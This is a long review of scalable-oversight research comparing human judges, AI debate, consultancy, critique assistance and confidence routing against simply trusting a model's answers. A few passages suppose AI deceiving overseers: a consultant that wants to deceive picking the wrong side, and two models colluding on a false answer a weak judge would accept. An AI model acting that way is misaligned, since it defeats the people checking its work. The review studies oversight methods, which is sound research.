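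Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts trusted an AI assistant more appropriately when it showed search results and evidence than when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. The guidance that Recchia and colleagues tested was closer to the less successful approach, since it told people what to look for but left the searching to them. Giving people the evidence directly may work better.

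If confirmation bias is the main problem, hiding the model's answer until people have done their research might help. In a small extra group, ten people researched the same 48 questions on the web with no AI help and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied more in this group, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four to six points among people who saw the model's answer. Seeing the answer seems to have pulled people toward the model's own score of 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones.

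This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the extra group. With ten people and scores this varied, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The researchers tried to use the two top scorers' skill by training GPT-4o on 72 records of those two people's research, taken from screen recordings. The trained model did no better on other questions than GPT-4o did when asked directly.

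Hiding the answer may also fail when judges can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding whether a powerful model's claim to be aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, is true. The judge knows what the model will claim, knows that it is usually right about other things, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true, so the judge could be biased before the protocol begins.

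### How much weight the results can bear

The strongest evidence that checking the model's answers did worse than accepting them comes from the first experiment, where people had a few minutes per question and only the model itself to check against. The second experiment was designed to compare research with and without guidance, and the researchers did not test whether either group differed from the model. After about 16 hours of research each, participants in both groups scored a point or two below 75%, roughly what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

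The guidance was weak. For each of the 12 questions the model got wrong, a specialist judged which of the six research questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The specialists approved 39% of the research questions overall and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. The overall share ranged from 22% for Lojban to 56% for surgery. Every wrong answer came with at least one useful research question, but participants had to pick it out and then answer it, and some research questions would have taken a long time to research properly.

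A newer model would probably write better research questions. It would also make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder for a layperson to find. So results from two 2023 models don't show whether the same protocol would do better or worse today.

Few of the judges had relevant training. Among those who answered the background questions, including the extra group, 16 had professional experience or advanced study in medicine, 10 had it in law, and three had learned an invented language. Recchia and colleagues note that confirmation bias may be weaker when evaluation is easier, such as when the judges are experts.

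Two-option questions make errors easier to correct. A judge who rejects the model's wrong answer is left with the right one, so a vague suspicion is enough. A judge who suspects an error in a long legal analysis or a piece of software still has to find it and work out what should replace it. However, these outputs often contain details that a judge can test separately, such as whether a program runs, which isn't possible with a choice between A and B.

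## Does hearing both sides beat trusting the model?

Recchia and colleagues showed some of their participants an argument for each answer, and this may have helped them on the questions the model got wrong. Debate goes further by letting two AIs reply to each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who would miss a flaw in an argument might still recognize it once an opponent points it out.

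Many experiments have compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI, but few have compared debate with accepting the model's own answer.

### How the protocols work

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of both protocols at Google DeepMind. For a debate, they took a question with two possible answers and assigned one to each of two copies of the same model. Each copy wrote an opening argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's. The copies then read both openings, and each wrote a second argument and then a third. A judge read the whole exchange and picked an answer.

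In assigned consultancy, the researchers gave one model, the consultant, an answer to defend. The judge read its argument and asked questions, the consultant replied, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge chose an answer. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. They meant this even split to represent a worst case, in which the people giving feedback during training could not tell right answers from wrong ones, leaving the model equally likely to argue for either.

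In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway, so always agreeing with it is plain deference.

These protocols differ in how much the judge learns about the model's own opinion. An open consultant reveals it immediately. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge sees one argument for each answer and gets no direct sign of which answer the model would have chosen. The arguments then have to be good enough to make up for that missing information.

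### Early results with a hidden text

The first experiments were two studies from 2022 in which people argued for opposing answers to questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. One or two rounds of argument did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when only the debaters could read the story. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after assigned consultancy. But Kenton and colleagues note that this worked with skilled human debaters and failed when GPT-4 replaced them.

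In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI debaters. They again hid the story from the judges, who were either people or weaker AI models. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and their accuracy rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. These quotations may explain much of the benefit. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's results suggest that judges did better with verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and extra rounds of debate did not help. The judges may have used the debaters mainly to find evidence, much as participants in the 2022 reading test used their assistant.

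### Why a balanced test says little about deference

Both of these studies used assigned consultants. A judge can look very good beside one and still be worse than the model.

Suppose a judge ends up right on 90% of the questions where an adviser defends the right answer and on 60% of those where it defends the wrong one. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge scores 75%, far above the 50% from always believing the adviser. Now let the adviser choose its own answers, and suppose it chooses correctly 90% of the time. The judge's score is

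0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%,

while always believing the adviser scores 90%. The judge is exactly as skilled as before. With a correction rate of 60% and a spoiling rate of 10%, this judge has a break-even point of about 86%, and the adviser has moved from one side of it to the other.

Even 87% is probably too high. Researchers often assign the model a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly, and a false argument is easier to spot when the question is easy. A model's own mistakes tend to be on harder questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges in their study were less accurate when a consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen itself than when it argued for one it had been assigned. If the judge in the example corrected only 40% of the adviser's real mistakes, the overall score would fall to 85% and the break-even point to 80%.

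So a researcher cannot just reweight the two rates from a balanced test by the model's accuracy. The correction rate has to be measured on mistakes the model actually makes.

### Should the AI choose its own side?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that researchers should let the consultant choose its side even if they suspect it would try to mislead them. In his proposal, developers first train the consultant with rewards for picking an answer and justifying it as convincingly as possible to a non-expert judge.

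If the best case for the right answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one, the consultant has to argue for the right answer to maximize its reward, whatever its other goals. The judge evaluates these arguments during training. Afterwards, people can ask the consultant which side it would defend and accept its answer without judging the argument. They are still deferring to the model, but training has given it a reason to choose the more defensible answer.

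Roger compared this with assigned consultancy, which also beats guessing only if the truth is more convincing. When the cases for both answers are equally convincing, assigned consultancy gives the right answer half the time, while an open consultant that wants to deceive can choose the wrong answer every time. Roger responded that anyone who knew a question was like this should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI.

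He also described conditions under which open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose that how convincing an argument is depends partly on luck. Across many questions, the best argument for the right answer has an average convincingness of ε and the best argument for the wrong answer has an average of −ε. Both vary around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A judge who hears both and picks the more convincing one is right with probability

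Φ(√2 · ε/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If ε is a tenth of σ, the judge is right about 56% of the time. But a consultant that cannot predict the luck in advance does best by going with the averages, which favor the truth on every question. It would choose the right answer every time.

The example assumes that the consultant knows which answer is true and that training has worked. It also assumes that putting the two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is.

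Khan objected to this last assumption. An expert could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson who saw only one might accept either. In a debate, the layperson sees both, and each side can attack the other's reasoning. So an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol, and Khan saw no reason to expect the truth to be more convincing when judges hear only one side.

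Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, largely because the arguments interact. But he thought that experiments would have to show when, and on which tasks, the interaction starts to matter. He also thought open consultancy had a practical advantage on problems that need long calculations. An open consultant can work out the answer before committing to it, while a debater with an assigned side risks producing a calculation that refutes its own position.

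Roger regarded open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes. A judge who simply trusts the consultant can therefore be no more accurate than the model's own knowledge allows. Debate could in principle do better, because an opponent might expose an error the model would make on its own.

### Testing debate on different kinds of task

Kenton and colleagues tested these ideas on nine sets of questions. Three involved a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Five gave the judge and debaters the same information and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The last consisted of college-level questions with images. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model. The judges were also AI models, either Gemini 1.5 Pro or one of three weaker models.

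The researchers also introduced open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have chosen and the other opposes it. For this, they reused their existing transcripts and identified which debater was defending the model's preferred answer, so the judges never learned which side that was.

The results depended on the kind of task:

| | Text hidden from the judge | Same text for everyone | Questions with images |
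|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own choice | 88% | 84% | 71% |
| Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Better | Better | Better |
| Debate compared with the judge answering alone | Better, except for the weakest judge | Mixed | No significant difference |
| Open consultancy compared with open debate | Better | Better for weaker judges, about equal for the strongest | About equal |

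Debate gave most judges information they needed when the text was hidden from them. But it was a poor substitute for the text itself, since even weak judges did best when they could read it.

When the judges and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. These two are the most relevant judges because they were weaker than the debaters but able to follow their arguments. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when judging copies of itself.

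Some of the failures happened because the judge did not use a good refutation. The researchers read 12 debates on logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the real flaw in its opponent's argument. So even when a false argument is easy to refute, the judge still has to recognize the refutation.

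### Catching more errors and losing more right answers

Under open consultancy, judges were highly accurate when the model had chosen the right answer and did badly when it had chosen the wrong one. They were about equally convinced in both cases, so they could not improve on a model this accurate.

In open debate, judges sided with the model's choice less often, so they caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Kenton and colleagues describe the first effect as large and the second as small. They consider debate the safer source of training feedback because it is less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes.

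The loss affects overall accuracy more, though, because the model is usually right. When the model is right 84% of the time, debate has to raise the correction rate by more than five points for every point it adds to the spoiling rate to improve overall accuracy. At 88% accuracy the ratio is about seven to one, and at 71% it is about two and a half to one. This is why judges could do much better on the model's errors under debate without being more accurate overall.

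In the first version of the results, weak judges scored lower under open consultancy than the consultant did alone. In an exchange with the researchers, Roger pointed out that the judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant, and suggested that their suspicion was cancelling much of the benefit of its advice.

His comment led the researchers to check their code and find a mistake. They had used the weak judge's answers, instead of the stronger model's, to determine which side the consultant would choose. After they corrected this, the weak judges' accuracy under open consultancy rose above their accuracy under open debate and roughly matched the consultant's own, so they would have gained little by trusting the consultant completely.

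The researchers still saw a reason to record the judge's verdict instead of the consultant's answer, because the verdict is the feedback a model would receive in training. But neither protocol clearly helped weak judges reach more accurate answers than they would have by accepting Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers.

### Debate with human judges

AI judges may be a poor guide to how people respond to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments on scientific and technological developments. Participants first chose between two statements and said how confident they were. They then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. One choice was whether, in the 1970s, the United States government banned supersonic passenger flight or funded research into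 it and concluded that it wasn't viable.

The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each debater argued for an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each consultant was also assigned a statement to argue for.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

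| | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |

People in the consultancy group changed their minds toward the right and wrong answers almost equally often, as we would expect if many of them followed a consultant that was right half the time. Their confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve. People who read debates mostly changed their minds toward the right answer.

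The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, most likely by chance, so its score would tend to rise when it answered again even if the debate had no effect. Its final score of 57.6% is also not clearly above guessing, because 92 people guessing at random would score at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This is a smaller gain, but the final score is clearly above guessing. Debate seems to have improved people's accuracy by about 10 points.

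It is much harder to argue that hearing both sides helped them beat the model. Carro and colleagues do not report how accurate Claude Opus 4.5 was on these questions when nobody had assigned it a side. They explain that a debater needs more than the ability to answer correctly, since it may also have to argue persuasively against the answer it would otherwise give. Without that accuracy figure, nobody can calculate how often people would have been right if they had trusted the model.

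The AI judges' scores give a rough indication of how accurate the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, would have been on its own. Before reading any debate, the five commercial models that served as judges scored between 85% and 93% on the same kind of question. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.5 because it did better than these models on standard benchmarks. If it was only as accurate as the worst of the five, people who accepted its answers would have scored about 85%, while people who read its debates scored 58%.

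Combining several people's judgments did not close this gap. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. These groups reached 65%, the highest score for any human protocol in the study.

For the AI judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes hurt:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
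| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% | < 0.01 |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The facts in these questions were probably in the AI judges' training data, so a debate could add little and might talk them out of what they already knew. Most people knew very little about the topics and had more to learn. The researchers also cite earlier DeepMind results, in which debate did not help judges that were very weak or that matched the debaters. But the gap between judge and debaters was largest for people, who still benefited, so its size cannot be the whole explanation.

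A 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues used a similar design with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and also divided judges by their prior beliefs. Debate again beat assigned consultancy. People's accuracy improved less than in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, but it started higher. Because the consultant was again assigned a side, this result, like the earlier ones, shows that adding an opponent helps but doesn't show whether adding a judge does.

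### Letting the models change their minds

Assigned debate makes one copy of the model defend an answer even if the model would otherwise reject it. The alternative is to start with two models that already disagree and let either one concede.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this on difficult multiple-choice questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They asked two models each question separately and kept the questions that exactly one model answered correctly. In their protocol, called disagreement resolution, the models read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the claim or step on which their disagreement depends. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns, and a weaker AI model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

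For comparison, the researchers ran debates in which neither model could concede. They also tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate arguments from both models and neither sees the other's. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
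| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

On average, accepting the answer of the stronger model in each pair was more accurate than any of the protocols Jiang and colleagues tested. They emphasize that disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points, but debate did no better than flipping a coin to decide which of the two models to believe.

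Accepting the stronger model's answer requires knowing which model is stronger. That would not have been difficult here, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking each did better than their partner on all three sets of questions. Disagreement resolution would be useful with two models of similar ability because it doesn't require knowing which is stronger.

The average also hides that disagreement resolution with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67.6%, almost three points more than Kimi alone. On graduate-level science questions, the gain over Kimi was 9 to 12 points, depending on the judge. The other pair, Claude and GPT-4o, also beat its stronger member on those questions, by 6 to 7 points. But on the hardest set, from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, that pair scored about 38% with disagreement resolution, while Claude alone scored 63.6%.

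How the models changed their answers helps explain the difference. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, whether or not it had been right, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude. Claude changed its answer in nearly half of its turns, slightly more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GLM and Kimi moved toward the right answer more often than away from it.

The judge had almost no influence on the outcome. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the models' shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached one. Disagreement resolution is therefore close to deferring to a single model, except that the judge defers to two models that have talked to each other. When it beats the stronger model, the improvement comes from that conversation, and the judge does not catch wrong answers that both models agree on.

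These figures cover only questions on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. When the models agree from the start, the protocol has no disagreement to resolve, so any gain across a full set of questions would be smaller. The researchers also assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer. Two models with a shared reason to mislead could agree on a false answer, which this judge would accept.

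### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a different kind of open debate. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The paper compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

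Since the critic was free to agree, nobody had to defend a position they believed was false. This also avoided a weakness of DeepMind's version of open debate, in which one side always had to oppose the model's answer, even when the answer was right.

Debate beat open consultancy for three of the five combinations of models tested and made no clear difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two combinations, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this.

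In the successful combinations, the judges usually worked through the problem and checked what the critic said. In the others, they checked much less once a critic was present. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts by one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

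Debate helped less when the judge was more skilled, because it no longer had to make up for the judge's weakness. On the programming problems, the researchers replaced one judge with a larger model, the same size as the debaters. The judge's score under open consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score under debate stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84.

These scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and recognizing wrong ones. A judge who accepts every solution never recognizes a wrong one, so they cannot score above 0.5. The measure therefore makes deference look very bad, and comparing these scores with a model's accuracy would be misleading.

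But we can roughly convert the debate score to ordinary accuracy. The proposer in that experiment solved about 74% of the programming problems when tested alone. If its solutions were right as often in the debates, a macro-F1 of 0.83 means the judge labeled about 85% to 89% of them correctly, depending on which kind of mistake it made more often. A judge that accepted every solution would have labeled about 74% correctly.

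This clearly beats accepting everything, but the task was easier than in the experiments where judges had to give the right answer themselves. Here, a judge got full credit for rejecting a wrong program, even if no one supplied a working one. Rejecting wrong programs is enough for deciding whether to reward a model in training, but not for someone who needs a working program.

Most of the benefit came from a single independent check, the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument between the critic and the proposer made no measurable difference. In all three successful combinations, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic itself, so accepting the critic's verdict without a judge would have worked about as well.

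## Do people with an AI critic find more errors than the critic alone?

In critique assistance, an AI critic lists possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides which are real. This should help if checking a suspected flaw is easier than finding it.

Deferring to the critic here means accepting every flaw on its list. A person can improve the list by deleting flaws the critic invented or adding real ones it missed, but only additions raise the number of real flaws found. Someone who only accepts or rejects the critic's suggestions can at best match its count of real flaws, and each real flaw they reject by mistake lowers their own count.

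As with answers, people with a critic can beat unaided people without adding anything to the critic's work.

### Planted flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at OpenAI. Paid labelers looked for flaws in summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. Half the time, they also saw up to eight criticisms from a model and could copy any into their own list with a click.

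Some of the summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that the writer had planted deliberately. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% of the time without it. The writers also judged which of the labelers' criticisms were valid. For every 100 summaries, the results work out as follows:

| | Valid criticisms | Invalid criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 62 | 23 |
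| Person with the critic | 96 | 39 |

People with the critic reported more real flaws and more false ones, in nearly the same proportion as before. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the ones they copied.

The experiment had no critic-alone condition, so it doesn't show whether people found more planted flaws than the model's suggestions already contained. In a separate test, labelers rated the model's criticisms helpful less often than human-written ones. The labelers may therefore have improved the list by leaving out bad suggestions.

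### Bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did compare people using an AI critic with the critic alone, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to comment on specific lines of code that ChatGPT had written. Most of its training used programs in which contractors had inserted subtle bugs, so the contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught the bug.

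The human reviewers were contractors who also produced training data for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code. When they worked with CriticGPT, their review started with its comments already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own.

Other contractors then scored the reviews without knowing who had written them. The researchers did not count individual flaws. They asked whether each review missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained at least one invented problem or one nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, the results were as follows:

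| | Thoroughness | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as the team | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), emphasized that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. But CriticGPT alone outperformed unaided people 63% of the time. Both figures are based on which reviews contractors preferred overall, and the difference is small enough to be chance, so they give no evidence that adding a person made the reviews better overall.

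### Catching flaws and inventing them

Jain and colleagues interpret the CriticGPT results to mean that the human-AI team could not outperform the AI alone. This is correct for thoroughness and fits the overall preferences, but it leaves out invented problems, which the team reported less often than CriticGPT did.

The team could report fewer invented problems than the critic just by reporting fewer problems overall. A critic alone can do the same by listing only the flaws it rates most likely to be real, though it then misses more real ones. The team therefore has to be compared with a critic that reports equally few invented problems.

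Suppose a set of programs contains 100 real flaws. A critic writes a long list with 60 of them and 40 invented ones. A person goes through the list and deletes 30 of the invented flaws, but also deletes five real ones by mistake and adds two that the critic missed. The same critic could instead have written a shorter, more cautious list:

| | Real flaws reported | Invented flaws reported |
|---|---|---|
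| Critic, long list | 60 | 40 |
| Critic, short list | 40 | 10 |
| Person editing the long list | 57 | 10 |

The person reports three fewer real flaws than the long list contains, so the answer to this section's question would be no. But the edited list is clearly better than the short one, with 17 more real flaws and no more invented ones. The person removed 30 invented flaws from the long list for a net loss of three real ones, so the edited list is also better than the long one if each invented flaw does more than a tenth as much harm as finding a real flaw does good. This comparison ignores the person's time.

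McAleese and colleagues made a similar comparison. For each program, they generated 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest score, which was its predicted quality plus a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also invented more problems. By varying the bonus, they found the best combinations of thoroughness and accuracy the critic could reach alone. Reviewers working with the critic did better than any of these combinations, so they contributed something that changing the critique's length could not.

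The natural bugs may have been unusually easy for the human reviewers, because a person had already caught them. Every program also had a known bug, so the test can't measure how often the team would have rejected a program that worked.

Finding more flaws also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors one correct and one incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between them and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them choose correctly. The researchers had generated many solutions to each problem to find a correct one, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

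### Reviewers who stopped looking

A person who reads the critic's list first may be less likely to find errors the critic missed. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 flaws in 12 short programs and analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers with professional experience. Some reviewers had no existing review to work from, others started with a review by GPT-4, and a third group started with a review that identified every planted flaw. The researchers had prepared this last review but presented it as the work of an AI.

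GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average. Reviewers who started from those reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as reviewers with no help. Reviewers with GPT-4's help may therefore have found slightly more than GPT-4 alone, but the comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median. Tufano and colleagues concluded that reviewers added almost no planted flaws to the ones GPT-4 had listed.

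Reviewers with GPT-4 reported 11.8 problems per program on average, compared with 7.7 for reviewers without it. But two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional problems as less serious than the planted flaws, and the researchers did not count how many of these were invented. GPT-4 also missed some serious flaws, such as a function that used base 8 instead of base 16 to write hexadecimal numbers.

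Reviewers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 listed and mostly commented on the same parts of the code. They commented on 371 different lines across all the programs, compared with 484 for reviewers working alone. Reviewers who received the complete list usually kept every planted flaw, but someone who accepted everything on the list would have done just as well.

Neither kind of AI review saved time, because reviewers had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Checking can be faster on other tasks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) found that having an AI mark likely errors in advance cut the time people spent per error from 71 seconds to 31, with no loss of quality.

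Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of a similar approach. Each of 50 students will submit a first review that they can't change afterwards, then either get AI feedback or continue unaided for the same amount of time. The trial will test whether the feedback helps the students, but not whether students with the feedback do better than the AI alone.

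### Studies from 2025 with an AI-alone comparison

No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people using an AI critic with the critic alone at listing flaws in code or text. The closest is *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which used multiple-choice exam questions. An AI critic compared two AI answers to a question, explained its reasoning and gave its own answer. A person then read two of these critiques and answered the question.

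The 32 participants were university graduates, and the questions covered high-school mathematics and English reading at a level beyond most of them. The AI was one of two Qwen2.5 models, a smaller one with 7 billion parameters and a larger one with 72 billion. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

| | Math, smaller model | Math, larger model | English, smaller model | English, larger model |
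|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 43.8 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Person reading two AI answers | 53.1 | 68.8 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
| Person reading two AI critiques | 56.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| AI critic alone | 47.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 65.6 |
| AI reading its own critiques | 50.8 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 68.0 |

People who read the critiques beat the critic in three of the four settings, by 5.5 to 8.6 percentage points. But the model also improved when it read its own critiques, which left people 2 to 6 points ahead of it in those three settings. Each percentage is out of 64 questions, so the largest lead over the critic is only five or six questions. Averaged over all four settings, people scored 64%, the critic 59%, and the model reading its own critiques 62%.

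People who read just the two AI answers were already far more accurate than people working alone, and adding critiques raised accuracy by only about two points on average.

Wen and colleagues also removed questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly, so people could not wrongly overrule its most reliable answers or correct its most persistent errors. On the remaining questions, the models' accuracies were low enough for a moderately skilled judge to beat.

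*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested how well specialists identify arousals, which are brief disturbances in sleep recordings. Specialists working with an AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual arousals, and some accepted its false alarms. But when they used a transparent version of the AI for quality control, they were often more accurate than the AI alone on the total counts that matter for diagnosis.

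### What is left for a person to add

Newer critics find more flaws, but some still raise many false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that describes computer hardware and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. A person could help by overturning the wrong rejections, but the paper recommends a cheaper option, such as combining different models or running a simulation when they disagree.

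As with the break-even point for answers, a person whose deletions improve a poor critic's list can make a good critic's list worse, because a good critic invents few flaws to delete. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers for scientific papers, found that one system caught 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviews caught 31%. Only about 4% of the flaws the system reported were invented, though the true share may be higher. The person in the earlier example deleted three quarters of the invented flaws and one in 12 of the real ones. If four of 100 comments were invented, the same person would delete three invented flaws and eight real ones.

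People may still be able to find errors that AI critics miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The study had no human reviewers, so we can't tell whether people would have noticed these omissions, and it did not measure false alarms. Its results also suggest a harder test for human reviewers, which is whether a person and a critic together find more errors than two critics do.

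OpenAI now uses an AI reviewer on every code change its staff propose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm).

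Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth showing only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right.

Programmers at OpenAI change their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but it doesn't show how well people tell correct comments from incorrect ones. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Nobody would then look for the bugs that the critic missed.

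## Can people improve on the model by checking only its doubtful answers?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged every answer the model gave, so they could replace any of its correct answers with a wrong one. Confidence routing limits these errors by keeping the answers the model is confident in and sending only the rest to people.

### How routing works

A typical version has five steps:

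1. Ask the model the same question many times and take its most common answer.
2. Measure its confidence, for example as the share of attempts that produced that answer.
3. Calibrate the confidence on questions with known answers. If the model is right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, treat 90% as 70%.
4. On questions with known answers, find a threshold below which people do better than the model.
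5. On new questions, keep the model's answers above the threshold and send the rest to people.

Suppose a model checks a sentence 33 times and the confidence threshold is 62%. If it calls the sentence accurate 30 times, its confidence is 91%, so its verdict is kept. If it calls the sentence accurate only 19 times, its confidence is 58%, so people decide.

Calibration changes the model's confidence figures but usually not the ranking of its answers by confidence, so a suitable threshold sends the same answers to people with or without it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence on two sets of exam-style questions was poorly calibrated but still useful for sorting answers into groups for people to audit. But calibration is important when a router compares the model's confidence with a person's, because both must be on the same scale.

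The gain over the model alone is

share of answers routed × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them).

When people are less accurate than the model overall, they can improve on it only if its confidence predicts its errors and they are more accurate than it is on the answers routed to them. If low confidence does predict errors, the model is less accurate than usual on the routed answers, so people have a lower accuracy to beat, though their own judgment is no better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people must correct more of the routed answers than they spoil, which is the break-even rule applied to part of the data.

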